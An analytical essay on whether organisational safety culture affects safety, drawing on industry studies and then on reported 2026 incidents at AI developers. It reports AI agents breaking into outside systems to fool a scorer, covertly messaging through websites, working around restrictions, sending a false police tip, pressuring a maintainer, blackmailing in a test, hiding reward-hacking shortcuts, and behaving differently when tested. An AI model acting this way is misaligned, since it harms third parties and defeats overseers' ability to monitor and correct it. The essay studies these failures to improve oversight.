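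Michael Christian and colleagues (2009) combined the results of 90 studies. The correlation between safety climate and injuries was −0.39 when researchers averaged the answers of a whole work group, but only −0.14 when they compared individual workers' answers with the same workers' injuries. A shared climate therefore seems to matter more than one person's opinion of it, although averaging also removes some of the noise in individual answers.

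One way to understand these figures is to imagine ranking the work groups by climate and splitting them into a better and a worse half. If climate were unrelated to injuries, 50% of the groups in the better half would also be in the safer half for injuries. The table shows how much each correlation would change that percentage, assuming both measures follow a bell curve.

| Finding | Correlation | Share of the better half for climate that is also in the safer half for injuries |
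|---|---|---|
| No link | 0 | 50% |
| Christian, individual workers | −0.14 | 54% |
| Christian, work groups | −0.39 | 63% |
| Beus, climate and later injuries | −0.24 | 58% |
| Beus, injuries and later climate | −0.29 | 59% |

A poor safety climate might lead to injuries, but injuries might also worsen the climate, because workers who have just seen a colleague get hurt may decide that their company does not care about safety. To test which comes first, Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) separated studies that measured climate before injuries from those that measured it afterwards. Injuries predicted later climate slightly better than climate predicted later injuries. The link probably runs both ways, so a company that improves its climate survey scores should expect a smaller fall in injuries than a simple correlation suggests.

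They also found that some surveys exaggerated the link by including questions about things other than climate. Workers' views of how committed their managers were to safety predicted injuries most reliably. Even when the climate precedes the accidents, another factor may cause both. A profitable company can afford new machines and enough staff, which reduce accidents and may also lead employees to give it good scores.

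Most of these studies count injuries to the workers themselves, such as falls and cuts, which can be a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had wrongly taken its declining injury rate as a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents. Staff had learned to hold the handrail, which helps prevent falls but does not control the pressure in a tank. AI researchers rarely get hurt at work, so preventing injuries to workers matters little for AI safety.

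Stephanie Morrow and colleagues (2014) compared a safety culture survey of 2,876 employees at 63 American nuclear plants with the plants' safety records. Plants with better survey scores tended to do better on several safety measures, and the links were clearer for the year of the survey than for the following year. With only 63 plants, a correlation has to be at least about 0.25 in size to pass the usual test of significance. A correlation of that size would put 58% of the plants with better cultures in the safer half. A regulator could use it as a warning sign, but it would not reliably predict which plant will have trouble. None of the plants had a major accident, so the study could only test whether culture is linked to smaller problems.

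### Training surgeons and nurses to speak up

The best way to find out whether culture affects safety is to change it and see what happens. Hospitals have tried this with surgical teams, where a nurse may notice a surgeon's mistake but hesitate to point it out.

The US Veterans Health Administration trained surgical teams in methods borrowed from aviation. Staff learned to challenge each other when they saw a risk, and to hold a briefing before each operation and a debriefing after it. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) compared 74 hospitals that had completed the training with 34 that had not yet completed it. Deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. The longer a hospital had been in the programme, the more its death rate had fallen.

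However, the hospitals that trained first were not chosen at random, and they started with a higher death rate. Their rate fell from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations a year, while the rate in the other hospitals fell from 15 to 14. Hospitals that have an unusually bad year often improve the next year anyway, so some of the extra improvement may not be due to the training. The programme also included checklists and regular coaching, so the study cannot show how much of the benefit came from staff speaking up.

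Surgical checklists have a more mixed record. Teams using the World Health Organization's version stop at three points to make checks, such as confirming the patient's identity and making sure no sponge has been left inside. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested it in eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison hospitals, but a later trial in Norway, which introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order, also found far fewer complications.

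Ontario then asked all its hospitals to use a checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted it. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The checklist could still have reduced deaths, since the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about a fifth, but a fall as large as the one in the first study would almost certainly have shown up.

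Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, suspected that many teams had ticked the boxes without having the conversations it called for. The hospitals in the early trials had volunteered and received help from researchers, and their staff may have wanted the checklist to work. If so, a checklist helps teams that are willing to use it but does not create that willingness. Ontario's hospitals also had fewer deaths to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

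### Bankers and coin tosses

Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal (2014) recruited 128 employees of a large international bank to test whether an industry's culture can make people less honest. Each employee tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, knowing which side would win on each toss. A winning toss could earn them $20, so they could make up to $200 by lying.

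The researchers could not tell who had lied, but they knew that honest people would win about half the time. Before the tosses, they randomly chose some of the bankers to answer questions about their work, to remind them of their professional identity. The others answered questions about everyday matters such as television. Bankers asked about everyday matters reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, while those asked about their work reported 58.2%, a difference of about two-thirds of a toss per person. The same kind of reminder had no such effect on people from other industries.

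The bankers were randomly assigned the questions they answered, so selection cannot explain the difference. The experiment suggested that bankers are as honest as other people until something reminds them of their job. It became well known as evidence that banking culture encourages dishonesty.

Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with a larger sample that included bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. Reminding them of their work did not make them significantly more dishonest. The first result may have been a fluke, or it may apply only to certain banks. Many of the later participants worked in ordinary commercial banking, where customs may differ from those of an international bank. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks had become wary of such research after the first study, so those that agreed to take part may have had the least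 to fear. If so, the original claim would still be much narrower. The two studies do not support a general claim about how banking affects people, and one experiment at one AI company would be just as weak a basis for a general claim about AI companies.

### What carries over to AI

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is less exceptional than many people in the field believe, and that its developers repeat mistakes other industries have already made. They describe how the risk staff of Silicon Valley Bank ran a test showing that rising interest rates could seriously harm the bank. The bank changed the assumptions in its model instead of reducing the risk, and collapsed about two and a half years later. NASA similarly relaxed its limits for O-ring damage. An AI company could do the same if a new model exceeded a danger threshold and the company then decided that the threshold had been too strict.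 Sometimes a threshold is too strict, but a change is easier to trust if people with no stake in the launch have approved it.

Another lesson from these industries is that safe parts do not guarantee a safe system. A model may do well on every test and still cause harm when a hospital connects it to patient records and a nurse has two minutes to check each answer. In Perrow's terms, AI agents that act quickly and pass work to each other are more tightly coupled than a chatbot whose user reads each reply, because people have less time to intervene.

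Kroll and colleagues also warn against assuming that managers can simply install a culture. A company may appoint an official critic, but experiments on group decisions have found that such critics have little effect when everyone knows the critic is playing a role. Critics need information, protection and some power over the decision. Ontario's checklists illustrate the same problem, since hospitals can introduce a form much faster than they can change how a surgeon responds to a nurse.

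Technology companies already have one practice that limits the pressure to launch. Engineers who keep large websites running agree with managers in advance on an error budget, which is the amount of failure they will tolerate. If a service may be down for 0.1% of a 90-day quarter, its budget is about 130 minutes. Once those minutes are used up, the team delays new features until the service is stable again. Managers can usually overrule the delay, but they have to explain why afterwards. The budget works because managers commit to it before they know which launch it will delay. It also helps that customers complain when a website goes down, so the company loses money if it ignores the problem. Many of the harms AI can do cost the company nothing, and Kroll and colleagues think regulation is necessary in such cases.

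Their own argument has the hindsight problem, because they draw most of their lessons from organisations that failed. They acknowledge that a lack of accidents cannot prove a safety practice works, and that researchers have seldom tested whether documents describing a model's limits make it safer. They also dismiss concern about future AI systems as a distraction from present harms. Readers who worry about such systems can still use the lessons about deadlines and ignored warnings, which do not depend on dismissing that concern.

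Some features of AI make the older lessons harder to apply. An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas an O-ring at a given temperature behaves the same way in a laboratory as in flight. Engineers could measure how much rubber a ring had lost, but AI researchers have no agreed measure of how close a model is to being dangerous. An AI company also releases only a few major models a year and may never learn that one of them harmed someone, while carrier crews land planes every day and see at once when a landing goes wrong.

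Because accidents are rare, aviation also learns from reports of near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, and in most cases the FAA will not penalise them for unintentional violations they report promptly. Pilots can be more frank with NASA because it has no power to punish them. A similar system for AI would let companies learn from each other's near misses. It would also give researchers records from companies that have not had a serious accident, which they would need to judge whether those companies' cultures differ from the cultures of companies that have.

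## Whether a company's culture affects the safety of its AI systems

AI companies have now had near misses too. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, all described failures in their testing or training. These accounts include some of the decisions that led to the failures. It is harder to show that culture explains those decisions, or that companies with better cultures build safer systems.

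### From culture to system

A company's culture can affect an AI system only through people's decisions, some of which change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. If a tool is broken and the model gets the answer by a forbidden method, a grader that checks only the answer will still reward it. An engineer could notice this by reading records of the model's attempts, but she may not spend two days doing so if her company praises people for finishing training runs early.

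Managers also decide how long to test a model. Suppose it misbehaves on one task in 1,000. A test of 3,000 tasks has a 95% chance of catching this, while a test of 500 has only a 39% chance. A manager who shortens the test to meet a launch date may never find the problem.

Other decisions don't change the model itself, but they affect how much harm it can do. Someone needs the power to delay a release and the willingness to use it. A company that learns within an hour that an agent has left its test environment can shut the agent down before much happens, but staff who expect blame for false alarms may take a week to report it.

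Even if culture affects a company's decisions and those decisions affect how safely its AI systems behave, the link between culture and safety could be weak. A careful company may not know how to train a dangerous habit out of a model, and a company can copy a rival's published method without being careful itself. If culture had a correlation of 0.5 with good decisions, good decisions had a correlation of 0.5 with safe behaviour, and culture had no other effect, the correlation between culture and safe behaviour would be 0.25.

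### What safety frameworks promise

Many AI companies publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice for each criterion from among the 12 would score 54%.

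Three of the criteria concern culture: whether leaders commit to managing risk, whether the company builds attention to risk into daily work, and whether staff can speak up. Eight companies scored 10% or less on the second criterion. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest on it, at 75%, because it promised regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. Anthropic scored 90% on the third. It promised in its framework to provide anonymous reporting, protect staff from retaliation and avoid contracts that would discourage former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI scored 25% because it mentioned a whistleblowing policy in its framework but did not promise not to retaliate.

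These scores measure what companies promise to do. Elon Musk's company xAI scored 75% for speaking up and 50% on each of the other two culture criteria. Yet Stelling and colleagues note that it released its Grok 4 model without publishing the test results its framework had led people to expect. A draft of the framework had set specific limits for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the limits for hacking, and the final version, published a month after the model, no longer contained them.

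A low score can mislead too, since a company may do more than it publishes. Google DeepMind scored only 12% for governance, partly because its framework mentions "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without saying which they are. Its staff may know exactly who decides. Stelling and colleagues accept that outsiders cannot tell without independent audits. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which scored 90% for speaking up. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were generous to G42.

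### Grading the companies

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They relied mainly on public evidence and on a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. The areas most relevant to culture and model behaviour are governance and accountability, which includes the treatment of whistleblowers, and current harms, which includes models' results on safety tests, privacy, past incidents and military use.

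| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | D− | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | C− |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Companies with better governance grades also tend to have better grades for current harms, but this is weak evidence that governance makes models safer. The rank correlation across the nine companies is 0.83, which would pass the usual test of statistical significance. Without the three leading companies, it falls to 0.35, which could easily be due to chance. The leaders are also rich enough to pay for both good governance and good safety engineering, and reviewers who admire a company may grade it generously in every area.

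One indicator is whether employees feel able to report concerns. Reviewers judge this from leaders' behaviour, outside evidence and past incidents, without surveying employees. This evidence can sometimes show that a company's practice differs from its policy. The reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable but that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a contract that barred criticism. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture because it relies on documents and observable practices.

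Outsiders may also know little about a company's safety problems when they rate it. The index ranked OpenAI first in the industry for risk assessment, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. By then, an OpenAI team had already seen agents reach the internet without permission during tests, but the company had not made this public.

### Auditing culture from the inside

Auditors with access to a company's staff and records could learn more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine whole companies as well as individual models, because the same model can be safe in one organisation and dangerous in another. Auditors would interview employees and read records of how the company made safety decisions. They would periodically review slow-changing matters such as safety culture, and return after a major release or a serious incident.

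The proposal has four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice in AI. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's own statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit.

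An audit could turn into a form-filling exercise, as Brundage and colleagues warn. Staff who know why the auditor has come can give the approved answers. Asking about events instead of attitudes would help. An auditor could pick the last 20 serious alerts, find out how staff handled each one, and ask the people on duty whether they felt free to stop the work. Companies that pay their own auditors may also get lenient ones, so Brundage and colleagues want researchers to look urgently for other ways to fund audits.

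### Do models resemble their makers?

If a company's culture shapes its models, models from different companies should differ in ways that reflect those cultures. Researchers have looked for such differences mostly in political opinions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2023) gave models about 1,500 questions from American opinion surveys. Models that OpenAI had trained on people's ratings of answers gave responses closer to the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans than models without such training did. But raters are often contractors, so the models may have picked up the raters' opinions rather than those of OpenAI's staff.

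In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe thousands of political figures and checked how favourable each description was. Chinese and Western models differed, and so did models from different American companies. But the same model gave different assessments in different languages, which suggests that its training text matters as well as who built it. Chinese law also restricts what chatbots may say about politics, whatever their engineers believe.

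David Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots from many developers, and most scored left of centre. Companies with different cultures had produced chatbots with similar political opinions. The companies may have used similar data or copied each other's methods, or their staff may share an industry-wide culture.

xAI's Grok 4 is an unusually direct case. In July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. xAI explained that the model knew which company had built it and looked for what the company or Musk had said. The company then changed the model's instructions. A founder's views had affected the answers, apparently without anyone having decided that they should.

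Political opinions are a poor guide to safety. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested dangerous behaviour by placing 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. Each model read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek's R1 in 79%. Anthropic usually gets the best grades for safety, but its model did no better than the others. The scenario was artificial and these models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about today's products. Still, the result suggests that a careful company can build a model with a dangerous tendency. Anthropic's willingness to publish it may be better evidence of the company's culture than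 the result itself.

None of these studies measured the culture of the companies. Researchers could test whether models reflect their developers' views by putting the same questions to a developer's staff, its raters and its models. Anthropic has already surveyed more than 1,300 employees about AI. It could put the same questions to a version of Claude trained before the survey results came out, so that the model could not simply repeat them. If Claude's forecasts matched the staff's more closely than other models' forecasts did, that would be some evidence that a company's outlook influences its models.

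### The OpenAI intrusions

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The dates below come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
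|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff on call decided not to stop the test |
| 8–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data |
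| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigated a new alert and found that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced this publicly |

The decision on 27 June mattered because of earlier choices. According to an OpenAI employee cited in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the company carefully monitored agents on its coding platform but ran tests on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. OpenAI was therefore watching its models less closely in tests where it had deliberately removed some of their safeguards.

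Training mattered too. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a training run in which the model sometimes earned a reward after probing systems it was not supposed to touch, and did so more often as training went on. The test then gave agents a lot of time and some tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

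OpenAI later compared the simple instructions it had used in such tests with the fuller instructions and software it gives customers. In early experiments with the customer version, the AI's tendency to break into outside systems could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. This is the best evidence from the incident that an organisation's choices affect how its AI behaves, because OpenAI changed the set-up and measured the difference. It doesn't show that the company's culture led it to choose the simpler set-up for tests.

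There are signs that a company's culture may affect the safety of its AI systems. The employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which sounds like the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. Lawmakers have also cited a report that executives, when warned about poor monitoring, replied that tests had to move fast. But an alert that looks obvious in August may have looked like many harmless ones in June. An investigator testing Vaughan's explanation would need to know how many similar alerts staff had dismissed before, and whether they had become more willing to dismiss them. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during tests. The companies may share a careless habit, or they may all have underestimated what their newest models could do.

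OpenAI now expects the responsible teams to pause work if they receive an urgent alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Staff therefore need a reason to continue, whereas on 27 June they seem to have needed one to stop the test. This is roughly the reverse of what happened to the engineers on the night before Challenger's launch. The company also promised to monitor far more of its testing and training, and to clarify who is responsible for each kind of incident. In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026) said that it was tightening controls "at the cost of research velocity". The rule will be most useful if staff are not penalized for pausing a valuable experiment over a false alarm.

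### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach a day after finding the evidence. It first said that the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test. But METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 agents' records and found that the agents could already produce answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Forlini reports that OpenAI limited the review to the period from 7 to 13 July.

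OpenAI was slower to disclose another incident, in which its agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year to exchange messages. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. The Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman quoted a man named Leitner, who said he received an unsigned email about the incident a few hours after Reuters took its findings to OpenAI. He held "the people and organizations behind" the machine responsible.

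The US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman that researchers had found nearly 20,000 of the agents' posts on the site and believed OpenAI had known about the activity by June. He asked when the company had told its board's safety committee. Stelling and colleagues had given OpenAI 90% for having such a committee, but a committee can restrain executives only if it hears about problems in time. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) later reported that the agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorised messages, though this did not amount to hacking.

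American law did not require OpenAI to disclose even the Hugging Face breach. Booth explains that the laws in California and New York cover only incidents that risk mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Much of what the public learns therefore depends on the company's habits. NPR reported that by October, OpenAI had been reviewing its agents' activity and notifying affected organisations for months, and had promised outside evaluators more access. The company had also dismissed two researchers who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, for reasons they dispute.

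### A government tester makes a similar mistake

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking test with internet access on and some safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the person who ran the project. The institute said no harm resulted. It published its account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October.

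The institute sells no products, so a commercial launch date cannot explain why it left the test connected to the internet. Government testers also have deadlines, but the institute's testers may have misjudged a new model, as companies did. The case suggests that a safety mission does not protect an organisation from this kind of mistake.

Anthropic's training also played a part. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they thought they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests. Models from the same company can evidently differ a lot, so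 it is risky to judge a company's culture from one of them.

### Anthropic's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic also searched its own records and reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites. Usually, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

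Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. The police had treated the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The decision that mattered was to let models under test use the live internet without checking their activity quickly enough. In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a stronger measure than asking staff to be more careful because it works even when nobody is paying attention.

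The company carried out a review and published the results, though it might have avoided bad publicity by not looking. This is a point in favour of its culture, but the company acted after OpenAI's breach, when regulators and journalists were already asking questions. A review begun without that scrutiny would have been better evidence.

### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes the results of a mistake Google made in training. The company penalises models for taking shortcuts, such as satisfying a grader without doing the task properly. In one run, it accidentally applied the penalty to the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

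An engineer who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought that training was working well. Error counts were misleading in Edmondson's hospital study for a similar reason, because nurses who feared blame reported fewer errors. Google already had a policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning, but failed to carry it out. Someone then checked the hidden shortcuts as well as the visible ones, and Google published the numbers as a warning to others. The accident Google describes could have happened without a bad culture, and a good culture may have helped the company to catch it.

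### Why companies are hard to compare

Counting these incidents is not a reliable way to rank the companies. If one company has 20 incidents and publishes 15, while another has 60 and publishes six, the first will look two and a half times as dangerous even though the second had three times as many incidents. Nearly everything known about these four cases comes from organisations that investigated themselves or let somebody else investigate, and a company that never searches its records will have little to disclose.

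Capability and scale are confounders because they could affect both a company's culture and its number of incidents. A weaker model may never escape its test environment, however careless its developer is. A company that runs a hundred times as many agents will see rare failures more often. The companies with the most capable models also have large safety teams and attract the most scrutiny. As a result, the developers with the best safety grades could also have the most known incidents.

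Even perfect records would leave very few companies to compare. Researchers could rank them by culture and by safety, then calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and n is the number of companies. A result of 1 means that the rankings are identical. With seven companies, ρ must reach about 0.79 to pass the usual test, under which chance alone would produce a result that strong in either direction less than 5% of the time, so the rankings can differ very little. If the company with the best culture comes fourth for safety, and the three companies it drops behind each move up one place, Σd² is 12 and ρ is 0.786, which only just passes. One more swap that moved the rankings further apart would make it fail.

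A real but moderate effect of culture would therefore usually go undetected. The two sets of scores described earlier illustrate the problem. Five companies appear in both, and their rankings differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. This gives a correlation of 0.9, but with five companies, even a correlation that high is not statistically significant. The two rankings are also not independent, because the index used SaferAI's indicators to judge safety frameworks.

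Trying many measures increases the risk of false positives, as with the 51 categories of worry in the UCL survey. If researchers compared the index's 37 indicators with ten kinds of model behaviour, about 18 of the 370 correlations could pass a 5% significance test by chance, so they should choose the comparison they care about in advance.

### Studies that could do better

Researchers could test whether culture affects safety by comparing teams inside a company. A large lab may have 40 teams that train or test models, all with the same pay scheme, lawyers and computers. Researchers could survey each team about whether people feel able to stop work, then measure how well the team handles problems over the next year. Surveying first matters because incidents can change the answers. With 40 teams, a correlation of about 0.31 between the survey results and how well teams handle problems would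 be statistically significant at the 5% level. This method would miss the effect of any habit that all the teams share, which could include a company-wide rush to launch.

An auditor could solve the disclosure problem by inserting a harmless fault into a team's test results, such as a false record of an agent ignoring a restriction, and timing how long the team takes to report it. Because the auditor knows how many faults were planted, a team could not look safe by staying silent. Staff would have to know that these exercises happen, but not when, and managers should not punish those who miss a fault. Running the same exercise at several companies would allow a fairer comparison than published incidents do.

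Experiments could show whether a change in culture causes better decisions. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would have suited an experiment, but the company has already started to introduce it everywhere. Another lab could introduce a similar rule group by group, in random order, and compare how quickly each group stops a planted problem before and after. It could also randomly choose some team leaders to discuss their own mistakes with their staff, as in Coutifaris and Grant's experiment. If those teams then reported faults sooner, the lab would have evidence about culture itself, because the formal rules would be the same for everyone.

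To test whether a team's habits affect its system's behaviour, researchers could have several groups train copies of the same small model for the same task, after the lab changed how some randomly chosen groups worked. An outside tester who didn't know which group had trained which copy could then measure how often each copy took forbidden shortcuts. Small models are cheap enough for dozens of groups to take part, and the copies would all start with the same capability. The results might not carry over to the largest models, whose training involves far more people and money.
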